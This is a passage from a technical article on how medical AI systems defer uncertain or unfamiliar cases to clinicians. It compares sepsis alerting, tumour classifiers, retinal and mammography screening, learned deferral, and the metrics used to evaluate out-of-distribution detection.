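The estimate depends heavily on the predicted death rate. The rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so the death rate fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from the statistical model's prediction that mortality would have risen without COMPOSER, given the season, the number of patients, their illnesses and recent trends. This adjustment may be right, since sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, and most of the 145 days fell in winter. But every emergency department in the health system used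 COMPOSER during those months, so none can serve as a check on the prediction.

Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, which serves many patients with little access to other care. It did not change significantly at the other, a referral centre for complex cases. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that patients at the referral centre may have had other illnesses that limited the benefit of early treatment, and that staff may have worked differently because they knew they were being observed.

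Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster treatment could explain the lower mortality. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical test results, the study's formula predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse made that promise and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse saw no sign of infection. But nurses presumably notify doctors about the patients who look most ill, and those patients might have received antibiotics quickly without any alert.

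Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study cannot show how much the gate contributed. Every patient after the launch date had the whole system, including the risk model, the alert and months of staff training. To isolate the gate's effect, a trial would need a comparison group with the same model but no gate, and this study had none.

The gate's likely benefit is also indirect, because the gate can only prevent alerts and cannot itself speed up anyone's treatment. It might help if nurses take alerts more seriously when fewer of them are false, and the low rate of unanswered alerts fits this explanation. But other rules also reduced the number of alerts. The system did not alert nurses to patients who had already started the sepsis protocol, and after a nurse answered an alert, it sent no more about that patient for 8 or 12 hours.

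The study also measured outcomes only in patients with sepsis. The gate is meant to prevent false alarms in patients without sepsis, but the study did not assess whether those patients received unnecessary antibiotics.

### What happens to an indeterminate patient

Shashikumar and colleagues admit it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They propose grouping indeterminate cases by risk and by the amount of missing data, with a recommendation for each group. If many values are missing, for example, the recommendation could be to order more blood tests.

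In the emergency departments, nurses saw an alert only when a patient's risk score exceeded the threshold. An indeterminate patient has no score and so triggers no alert, just like a patient at low risk. The system also sends no alert if other conditions explain the patient's signs with higher confidence, according to Shamim Nemati, one of COMPOSER's developers, in a press release from UC San Diego Health (2024).

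This is an unusual form of deferral. The decision stays with the doctors and nurses already caring for the patient, but the alert does not show them that the model's answer was withheld. The 2021 article warns that a low score based on missing data could give staff false confidence. It suggests flagging such cases as indeterminate to prevent this, which can help only if staff see the flag.

A hospital can also use the rejections without showing them to nurses. *Making AI Algorithms Safer* suggests tracking the weekly or monthly rejection rate and updating the model according to a prepared plan if the rate changes. A sudden rise could reveal a new laboratory device or a change in how staff record data, and the hospital would not have to wait for confirmed diagnoses. In the emergency departments, the team monitored whether the typical value of each input stayed within limits, and regularly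 checked how many cases of sepsis the model caught and how many of its alerts were correct. The team had not needed to retrain the model by the time of the 2024 study.

By 2025, the team had built a successor that uses a language model to read clinical notes. *COMPOSER-LLM* explains that when the original model's prediction is uncertain, the language model looks for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it, such as liver cirrhosis. *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* defines uncertain cases as those with risk scores in a range where few alarms are correct. This is a confidence gate that sends cases to another model instead of to a person.

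The supplement compares the same sepsis model with and without the language model, a type of comparison missing for the similarity gate. On past records, adding the language model's differential diagnosis raised the share of alarms that were correct from 27.2% to 57.3% and reduced false alarms from 0.036 to 0.008 per patient-hour. It also lowered the share of sepsis cases caught from 76.7% to 72.8%.

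The team then ran the successor in emergency departments in silent mode, making predictions for current patients without showing staff the results. About 58% of its alarms were right. It is unclear whether the emergency departments still used the original COMPOSER in 2026. Other hospitals may find the original hard to copy, since it took more than $10 million in research grants over five years.

### Gates that score something else

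Medicine also uses gates that do not measure similarity to the training data. Some pathologists use a program that identifies brain tumours from chemical marks on the tumour's DNA and reports a match only if its confidence is high enough. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, rejects those of poor quality. In PRAIM, a large German study of breast screening, software sorted mammograms by how suspicious they looked.

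| System | What it scores | What it rejects | How often | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Similarity to reference records | Records too unusual for both reference sets | About 20% of non-septic and 8% of septic hours | No alert, and a new attempt an hour later |
| Brain tumour classifier | Confidence in the best match | Scores below 0.9 | About 12% of tumours in an early clinical test | The pathologist relies on other evidence |
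| IDx-DR | Image quality | Photographs it cannot grade | About 4% of patients in its main trial | New photographs, then an eye specialist |
| PRAIM software | Suspicion of cancer | Nothing outright, but it leaves intermediate scores unlabelled | Less than half of examinations | Radiologists read the mammogram without a label |

### Tumour classifiers

DNA methylation is the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA. Its pattern differs between kinds of tumour, and a laboratory can measure it at hundreds of thousands of sites at once. Capper and colleagues introduced the best-known classifier of these patterns in 2018, using 2,801 reference samples from 91 classes of brain tumour and normal tissue. It is a random forest followed by a step that turns the trees' votes into a calibrated score, meaning that about 90% of samples scoring 0.9 should belong to the predicted class.

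The usual cutoff for reporting a match is 0.9. In the first clinical test, on 1,104 tumours, about 88% reached it. For the rest, the pathologist still has the tumour's appearance under the microscope and other genetic tests. Deferral is relatively safe because the classifier adds to a diagnosis the pathologist would make anyway.

A confidence cutoff doesn't reliably catch tumour types missing from the reference set. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined 33 tumours from clinical practice that were outside the training data and that a classifier in clinical use had misidentified. A neural-network classifier gave 14 of the 33 a score above 0.9, so a cutoff of 0.9 would have let those 14 wrong answers through. The team chose these tumours because the clinical classifier had failed on them,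 so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Alom and colleagues therefore propose a similarity gate. They train a network to classify tumours and use its features to find one main direction for each class. If a new tumour's features do not point along any of these directions, the gate flags the tumour as foreign. Like COMPOSER's score, the gate depends on the direction of the features, but it compares each tumour with one direction per class instead of with every reference case.

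The first tests used tumours of very different kinds. With a network trained on sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue), the gate separated sarcomas from brain tumours with an AUROC of 0.976. When set to catch 95% of the brain tumours, it also flagged about 7% of ordinary sarcomas. In the reverse test, with a network trained on brain tumours, catching 95% of the sarcomas meant flagging about 13% of ordinary brain tumours. A plain nearest-neighbour score did almost as well in the sarcoma test, with an AUROC of 0.974, so the new formula matters less than adding a gate.

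On the 33 clinical tumours, the AUROC was about 0.97 to 0.98. This result is more relevant to hospitals because the tumours had caused real errors. But the familiar samples came from a public collection, while the 33 foreign ones came from clinical practice at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, and six of the 33 were run on a newer version of the laboratory array. The gate may therefore have responded partly to differences in how laboratories processed the samples. To rule this out, the team would have to show that the gate accepts familiar tumours from the same hospital, run on the same arrays.

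The few clinical tumours that the gate accepted were closely related to classes in the training data and had similar genetic causes. These are also the tumours a classifier might most easily confuse with a known class, so this gate has the same weakness as gates that miss a new disease because it resembles an old one.

Alom and colleagues suggest that a flagged tumour should be reviewed by a specialist pathologist, undergo further genetic tests or be discussed by a panel of cancer experts. These instructions are more specific than those COMPOSER's users had for indeterminate cases. The tumour gate still needs a prospective clinical test.

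### Image quality in retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect this damage without a doctor interpreting the photographs. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software checks the quality of the photographs before it looks for disease. If the quality is too low, staff take new photographs, sometimes after using drops to widen the pupils. If the quality is still too low, the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

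In the main trial, IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of the patients with a usable reference diagnosis (819 of 852). The gate rejected few patients partly because staff could correct the problem while the patient was still in the room. COMPOSER's gate also allows later attempts, but nobody receives a request for the missing measurement.

A quality check is easier to explain than a similarity score, since staff can usually see that a photograph is blurred. But it predictably misses some unfamiliar inputs. A sharp photograph of an eye with an unrelated disease can pass, because the check only establishes that the retina is visible. Detecting such inputs requires another gate, even if the quality check is perfect.

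Rejection rates can be much higher outside a trial. When Google tested a different retinal screening system in clinics in Thailand, the system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and some of the rejected images looked readable to them. The 21% is not directly comparable to the 4% in the IDx-DR trial, which counts patients after repeated attempts rather than individual images. But a quality threshold that works in good conditions can create a lot of extra work elsewhere, and some patients in Thailand had to travel to another hospital to see a specialist.

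### Triage in breast screening

In German breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a group of radiologists decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The PRAIM study, published in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, and radiologists used AI software for 260,739 of them.

The software scores each examination for how likely it is to show cancer, and two thresholds divide the scores into three groups. It labels examinations with very low scores as normal, and more than half of all examinations were in this group. If the score is very high but a radiologist has judged the mammogram unsuspicious, the software displays a warning and prompts the radiologist to look again. Examinations with intermediate scores get no label, much like cases in the middle band of Chow's example, where the machine's confidence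 is too low for a decision.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while calling back about the same share of women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups were not randomised, although the researchers adjusted for differences between them. The study also compared using the whole package with not using it, so, like the COMPOSER study, it does not isolate the effect of the thresholds.

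None of the scores measures whether a mammogram resembles the training data. An image unlike that data could still get a very low score and a "normal" label, and the triage rule would treat it like any other confident answer.

The radiologists guarded against such errors by still reading the examinations that the software had labelled normal. They sent some of these for further review and found 20 cancers. If the software had cleared low-scoring mammograms on its own, those 20 women would have been told their mammograms were normal. The software's warnings for high scores also corrected radiologists' readings and led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

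## What happens when a case is handed to a clinician

In the earlier 1,000-case example, the model makes 40 errors on the 800 cases it handles and would have made 60 on the 200 deferred cases, an error rate of 30% on those cases. If clinicians get 10% of the deferred cases wrong, they make 20 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 60. If they get 35% wrong, they make 70 errors, and the total rises to 110, although selective error is still 5%.

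A gate therefore reduces errors only if clinicians do better on the deferred cases than the model would have done on the same cases. If the gate defers a share $d$ of all cases, and clinicians and the model have error rates $h$ and $m$ on that share, then

$$\text{change in overall error rate} = d\,(h - m)$$

Clinicians' average accuracy doesn't determine whether $h$ is below $m$. Suppose they err on 4% of the 800 accepted cases and 35% of the 200 deferred ones. Working alone, they would make 102 errors, about as many as the model's 100. With the gate, the total is 110, more than either would make alone. If the model instead handled the 200 deferred cases and clinicians handled the rest, there would be 92 errors.

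### Cases that people also find hard

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) examines deferral using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of the photographs contain no animal, and conservationists want to discard the empty ones before anyone identifies species. A group of models scored each photograph for how likely it was to show an animal, and photographs with scores between two thresholds went to a person, so the gate used confidence rather than similarity. The team looked for the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy under a cap on deferrals, and settled on deferring about 1% of photographs.

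The models were right on 97.8% of the photographs the gate accepted and on 57.7% of those it deferred. People also did poorly on the deferred photographs, although individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of all photographs. In a test, 198 people from an online panel each labelled 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the models were right on exactly half. When participants did not see the models' prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the models got right and on 50.5% of the others, which is no better than guessing.

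These figures roughly suggest that if the models are right on 57.7% of deferred photographs, people would be right on about 60%, so handing the photographs to people gains about two percentage points. Most participants had no special experience with such photographs, and the gain might be larger with naturalists. But a person's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a gate defers.

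### When clinicians see that a prediction is missing

Jabbour and colleagues, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a similar test with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The condition has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case requires three decisions.

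Each clinician decided how to treat the patients in nine written cases. The first three cases included no AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced each withheld prediction, while predictions about the patient's other possible conditions stayed on the screen.

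The table shows results for the decisions on which the model was mostly wrong. False positives are treatments given to patients who did not need them, as a share of all decisions where no treatment was needed. False negatives are needed treatments that clinicians did not give.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
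| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians perform worse, and withholding those predictions recovered part of the loss. The remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but false negatives rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

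The comparison with no AI is weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups, because clinicians always saw the cases without AI first and may have tired or changed pace afterwards. Between the randomised AI groups, withholding the predictions cut false positives from 55% to 41% but barely changed false negatives. The evidence that withholding predictions fails to prevent missed treatments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes them.

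The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses, not a similarity score, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. In the 1,000-case example, 70% of the answers the gate discards are correct. A real gate would therefore often withhold correct answers that clinicians could have used, and the study does not measure that loss.

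Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen for other conditions may also have made those conditions come to mind more easily. If the second explanation is right, a gate that withholds all predictions for a patient might avoid the problem.

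False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might help, but the study was too small to compare these groups formally, and the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more often physicians. The test took place in an online survey, without the pressure of treating a real patient.

### Hiding the answer, adding a warning or deferring silently

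A hospital that installs a gate has to decide what the clinician sees when a case fails the check. It can hide the model's answer and tell the clinician it did, show the answer with a warning, or hide the answer without notice.

The Serengeti experiment compared versions of all three. Participants were right on 61.9% of photographs when they were told only that the model had deferred, and on 58.4% when they were told nothing about the model. Accuracy was about 59% with both the deferral notice and the prediction, and about 56% with the prediction alone. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long participants spent on each photograph. They also doubt that the four displays would rank the same way for other tasks or for experts.

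In this experiment, seeing the bare prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Hiding the prediction would therefore improve accuracy overall if the model is wrong on more than about 37% of the deferred cases, since $5.1/(5.1+8.7) = 0.37$. In the 1,000-case example the model is wrong on only 30% of them, so showing the prediction would be slightly better. The figures for radiologists are surely different, but a hospital could measure them in the same way.

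A warning can also be graded. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) converted a similarity score into a number from 0 to 100 that patients could read. They set a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Inputs that passed got values from 90 to 100, and the rest got values from 90 down to 0, with lower values for inputs further beyond the threshold.

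In one study, 192 people from an online marketplace saw a similarity score alongside simulated results from apps that check skin photographs, lung sounds or hand tremor. Compared with seeing no score, a high score made participants trust a result more and a low score made them trust it less. The score had a smaller effect on whether they would act on the result. The study did not measure whether participants made better decisions, and they knew the results were someone else's.

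In the same paper, the skin model's accuracy was 92% on images like its training data and 74% on a related collection. A Mahalanobis score set to accept 95% of familiar images flagged only about 10% of the related images, so about 90% of them would have been shown with a number of 90 or more. Since high numbers raise trust, patients would have trusted the model more on a collection where it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

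In silent deferral, the clinician sees neither the model's answer nor a notice that it deferred, so there is no answer to mislead them and no notice to misread. This works if the clinician would examine the case from scratch anyway, as a radiologist does with an unread film. It is riskier in a system that issues alerts only when something is wrong, because the clinician can't tell a deferral from a finding that the patient is probably fine. The indeterminate sepsis cases described earlier have this problem.

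### Learning to defer

A similarity gate uses no information about the person who receives the case. It would defer the same films to a professor of radiology and to a first-year trainee. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also estimate how likely the human is to be wrong. Let $r(X)$ be 1 if the system defers case $X$ and 0 otherwise, let $f(X)$ be the model's answer, $H$ the human's answer and $Y$ the truth, and let $c$ be the cost of the human's time relative to one error. The system minimises

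$$E\big[(1-r(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq Y\} + r(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{H\neq Y\} + c)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The best rule defers a case $x$ when

$$P(H\neq Y \mid x) + c \;<\; P(f(x)\neq Y \mid x)$$

This applies the break-even condition to each case separately. It is Chow's rule, except that the penalty for deferring a case depends on how likely the human is to get it wrong.

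Developers cannot train a network on this objective directly, because $r$ jumps between 0 and 1, giving the training procedure no slope to follow. Researchers have instead designed smooth substitutes that lead to the same best rule. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes these substitutes and applies the idea to individual pixels of a scan. Other versions handle several experts, or training sets with few expert decisions.

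The best-known medical system is CoDoC, which a team mostly from Google and DeepMind described in a 2022 preprint and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues), treats the diagnostic model as a product that the hospital cannot modify. For each of a set of past cases, CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each score. If radiologists were right on 85% of past mammograms scoring around 0.4 and the model on 70%, CoDoC would defer new mammograms with that score to a radiologist. Developers can also give missed cancers more weight than false alarms.

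The team simulated the system on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Compared with the usual two readers plus arbitration, it would have found as many cancers, recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48, and needed 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1. The preprint reports a 25% drop in false positives, but the specificities it lists (96.1% and 96.9%) imply a drop of about a fifth.

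The results for tuberculosis were less favourable to deferral. In Dhaka, five commercial programs and a group of radiologists had judged chest X-rays to decide who needed a genetic test for the disease, and all five programs did better than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to radiologists still improved specificity for three of the programs, by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but radiologists had to read the X-rays of roughly one in every three or four patients. Deferral did not help the two best programs. The team found almost nothing to gain even when they fitted the deferral rule to the test films themselves and let it defer up to ten separate bands of scores. For those two programs, no rule based on the confidence score could have picked out a useful set of cases for the radiologists.

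The CoDoC simulation used readings already on record, so it assumes that radiologists would read a deferred film as they read any other. The Serengeti experiment found that people's accuracy changes with what they know about the deferral. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can measure the effect.

Later work has mostly refined how cases are divided between the model and the clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing cases this way reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add a third option, in which the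 system defers a case but still shows its answer. They report that this outperformed ordinary learning to defer, the AI alone, and human readers with or without AI guidance. For each deferred case, the system chooses whether to show its answer, whereas most gates either always show it or always hide it.

Handing over cases can improve results even when the receiver is worse than the model on average. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) used two programs that look for side effects of drugs in medical text. The first had an F1 score of 0.911 and the second only 0.765, but the second missed fewer side effects. A learned rule that sent 7% of the sentences to the second program raised the score to 0.928. A plain confidence threshold reached 0.921, and Kondadadi and Ortega warn that differences below 0.01 may be due to chance, so the learned rule was not clearly better.

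### How the two approaches divide the same cases

The hypothetical error rates below show where a similarity gate and learned deferral would disagree. The last column assumes that the deferral rule was trained on many cases of each kind and does not take the clinician's time into account.

| Chest film | Model's error rate | Clinician's error rate | Similarity gate | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
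| Faint tumour, familiar scanner | 40% | 15% | Accepts | Defers |
| Clear film, new scanner | 5% | 8% | Defers | Uses the model |
| Film blurred by movement | 45% | 40% | Defers | Defers |

Learned deferral makes better use of both the model and the clinician in the first two rows. In the third row, it defers to the clinician for a gain of five points. The sensible response there is to take another film, but learned deferral doesn't have that option.

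A learned deferral rule depends on past cases, so it has no record of how the model or the clinician performs on the first film from a new scanner. CoDoC uses only the model's confidence score, so it would treat a foot X-ray just like a chest X-ray with the same score. Similarity gates are meant for such inputs and can work from scans alone, whereas learned deferral needs a confirmed diagnosis and a clinician's opinion for every case it learns from. When CoDoC's mammography model did worse at an American centre, the team refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 of the centre's own cases, records that a new clinic would not have for years. After the refit, the model and radiologists together did better than either alone, with the radiologists reading about half the cases.

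A hospital could use both a similarity gate and a deferral rule. The gate would catch inputs unlike those used to develop the deferral rule, and the rule would then allocate the remaining cases between the model and clinicians.

### Workload and delay

Whether a gate saves work depends on what the hospital did before. If clinicians used to read all 1,000 cases and now read only the 200 deferred ones, they read 80% fewer. If they still read every case and use the model's output only as advice, the gate doesn't reduce the number they read. If the model used to handle every case alone, the gate adds 200 cases for clinicians to read.

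The number of deferred cases also understates the work, because these cases tend to take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their gate would cut a month of sorting photographs from 302 hours to about 3. They get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs, but they also say that an easy photograph takes about one second. If only the deferred 1% take ten seconds each, sorting everything by hand would take about 33 hours, and the deferred photographs would account for about 9% of that time.

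Work can also move elsewhere in the hospital. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms because software had excluded the low-risk ones. The programme found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women, all of whom needed further tests. The software sorted mammograms by suspicion of cancer, so we can infer little from the result about how many women would be recalled under a similarity gate.

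Similarity gates pose a particular staffing problem because their deferrals arrive together. A department that reads 1,000 films a day might plan for the gate to defer 5% of them, which would take two and a half hours of a radiologist's time at three minutes per film. If a new scanner pushes the rate to 40%, the department needs 20 hours a day. It can cap the number of deferrals, as Bondi and colleagues did, but then the gate accepts films it would otherwise have deferred, and the safety threshold in effect depends on how many staff are available.

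The cost $c$ should include the harm caused by delay. In the 1,000-case example, clinicians who err on 10% of deferred cases prevent 20 errors for every 100 cases they take over. If those patients have to wait until morning for a clinician, deferral is worthwhile only if the wait harms fewer than 20 in 100 of them as badly as a wrong answer would. That is likely for a suspicious mole but doubtful for a suspected stroke. CoDoC's simulations counted readings but did not measure how long patients would wait for them.

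If no specialist is available, the break-even comparison is between the model and whatever happens instead. A nurse may make the decision, the patient may travel to another hospital, as some did in the Thai eye-screening programme, or nobody may read the scan. The model's answer, with a clear warning, could be the better choice even on an unfamiliar input if its error rate on such inputs is known to be tolerable. Some clinics have a safer fallback. In tuberculosis screening, clinics use the X-ray only to decide who gets the genetic test, so a clinic without a radiologist could send every deferred patient straight to the test. This adds a test for each deferred patient, which the clinic can budget for in advance if it knows roughly how many films the gate will reject.

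## How to test whether a gate works

A clinic that buys software with a gate needs to know how many of its own films the gate will reject and whether it will reject the right ones. The manufacturer can report how many films the gate rejects at the hospitals that supplied the development data, but the third premise of the safety argument is that the score and the threshold keep working at new sites and over time. A clinic can learn little about this from most published tests of similarity scores, because they only measure how well a score separates two collections of inputs.

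### What AUROC measures

The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the share of familiar-foreign pairs in which the foreign input scores as less familiar. Suppose three familiar scans lie at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the training data, and two foreign scans lie at distances of 3 and 5. The foreign scan is farther away in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it doesn't require the tester to choose a threshold and doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are. But a hospital has to choose a threshold, and the number of useless deferrals depends heavily on how rare foreign inputs are.

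AUROC can also improve while performance gets worse at the threshold a hospital would use. In *AnomalyClaw* (2026), a system for finding anomalies in images improved AUROC on brain tumour scans but raised the false-positive rate by about 3 percentage points at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

The choice of foreign inputs matters even more. Suppose a score separates foot X-rays from chest X-rays perfectly but has an AUROC of only 0.6 for chest films from a new scanner. If nine in ten of the foreign test films show feet and the rest come from the new scanner, the combined AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. A buyer who sees only the combined figure would not suspect that the score barely detects films from the new scanner.

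### Obvious and subtle differences

Researchers therefore separate "far" foreign inputs, which differ a lot from the training data, from "near" ones, which resemble it. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, did this for medical images, using 14 datasets and 24 scores that developers can add to an existing model. They trained three models:

- The tissue model sorts small patches of stained tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. The near inputs come from other cancers, some of them in dogs, and the far ones are cervical and breast cell samples prepared with other stains.
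- The surgery model names the instrument in video frames of gallbladder removals. The near inputs show other instruments and operations, including robotic kidney surgery on pigs. The far ones show bowel polyps and cataract surgery.
- The brain model tells Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on MRI scans. The near inputs are scans of strokes and tumours, and CT scans of the head. The far ones show the heart and abdomen.

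The table gives the AUROC of four of the scores.

| Score | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Largest output probability | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

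On the tissue data, three of the four scores detect far inputs fairly well but are not much better than guessing on near ones. On the surgery data, the same three do worse on far inputs than on near ones. A network trained to recognise instruments may not encode the difference between a cataract operation and a gallbladder operation, even though a person would find those much easier to tell apart than two abdominal operations.

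Scores based on confidence did worst, and Gutbrod and colleagues found one reason in the surgery model. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar frames "grasper", but 94% when it gave frames from the robotic operations that label. The confidence scores therefore tended to rank the robotic frames as more familiar than the frames that actually were familiar, with an average AUROC of 0.34.

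Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the promising results of the Mahalanobis score that combines many layers may be misleading. The score uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it is good at detecting a different scanner or stain. It separated familiar from foreign tissue almost perfectly when the cancer, species, scanner and laboratory all differed, but did much worse when only the type of cell differed. Its layer weights were also fitted to examples of familiar and foreign images, which a hospital would not have for problems nobody anticipated.

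Without that score, the best average on near inputs was 0.81. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the score with that average also accepted about half of the near foreign images. Good results on everyday photographs did not predict good results on medical images. Scores based on a model's output tended to do better on photographs, while scores based on features tended to do better on medical images, so a developer who picks the winner of a general benchmark may choose a score that works poorly on medical images.

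Patients' records show a similar pattern. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 scores on two American databases of 54,826 and 18,180 intensive care patients. The far test checked whether a score fitted to one database could pick out patients from the other. One score used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it, and treated badly rebuilt records as unfamiliar. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 for one database and nearly 1 for the other.

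For the near test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues fitted the scores to patients over 70 and tested whether the scores could distinguish younger ones. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.50 in one database and 0.57 in the other, and no other score did much better. Part of the reason may be that many 65-year-olds in intensive care have records much like those of 75-year-olds. But they also corrupted records by multiplying one value by 10, which left no such overlap, and the best AUROC was still only 0.84 in one database and 0.78 in the other. Some of these errors would therefore get past a gate.

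The benchmark predates the newest methods, but its first author reached the same conclusion three years later in a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026). The thesis reports that current methods detect obvious differences but struggle with subtle ones. It also supports the first premise of the safety argument, because models did worse on out-of-distribution patients in two applications, predicting falls and comparing the quality of intensive care units. Comparisons between units usually set actual deaths against the number a model predicts, so a unit that treats many unusual patients could look better or worse than it is.

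### Risk-coverage curves

Even a perfect AUROC for detecting foreign inputs would not show that a gate catches the model's errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) measured both abilities across 56 image classifiers. A nearest-neighbour score separated foreign from familiar images with an average AUROC of 0.88, but wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. Another score, which looks for unusual correlations among features, had an AUROC of about 0.90 for foreign images and 0.50 for errors, which is no better than guessing.

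A more direct test is to plot selective error against coverage. The tester sorts labelled cases from most to least familiar and computes the model's error rate on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. In the 1,000-case example, the curve passes through 5% error at 80% coverage and reaches 10% at full coverage. A gate that defers at random produces a flat line at 10%. A perfect gate removes all 100 errors by deferring 100 cases, so its curve stays at zero up to 90% coverage. Even if a gate recognises foot X-rays well, it is not worth installing if its curve is close to the flat line.

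Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, so they can compare gates without fixing a threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area depends too much on the few highest-ranked cases. If a model gets one of ten cases wrong and that case ranks first, the selective error is 100% at 10% coverage, 50% at 20% coverage, and so on. Moving the error to second place lowers the average across the ten coverage levels by 10 percentage points, but moving it from ninth to tenth place lowers it by only 1.1.

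Traub and colleagues instead divide the accepted errors by all the cases that arrive:

$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{\text{errors among accepted cases}}{\text{all cases}} = \text{selective error} \times \text{coverage}$$

In the 1,000-case example, this is 40/1,000, or 4%. In the ten-case example, each step down the ranking now lowers the average by the same amount, 0.01. In practice, the change altered the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of the six datasets tested.

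A hospital will use only one threshold, so the point on the curve at that threshold matters more to it than the area under the curve. Traub and colleagues agree that ordinary selective error suits evaluation at a single threshold. The hospital should also check what a study means by "accepted", because a case that passes the gate may still go to a doctor. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a gate that aims to pass 80% of nodules and a second rule that sends passed nodules with intermediate probabilities to a radiologist. The study therefore also reports how many malignant nodules were assigned to biopsy, a radiologist's review or no biopsy, because the system could do the most harm to patients in the last group.

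A low deferral rate can also be misleading if the system avoids deferring by giving vague answers. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) tested a system that can answer with a list of possible diagnoses. With some models it rarely deferred, but its lists contained nearly every diagnosis. The paper recommends reporting the deferral rate together with the length of the lists and the results for the diagnosis the system handles worst. It leaves the threshold to the hospital, which has to decide how many reviews it can handle and how bad each kind of error is.

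### Why rare inputs are hard to test

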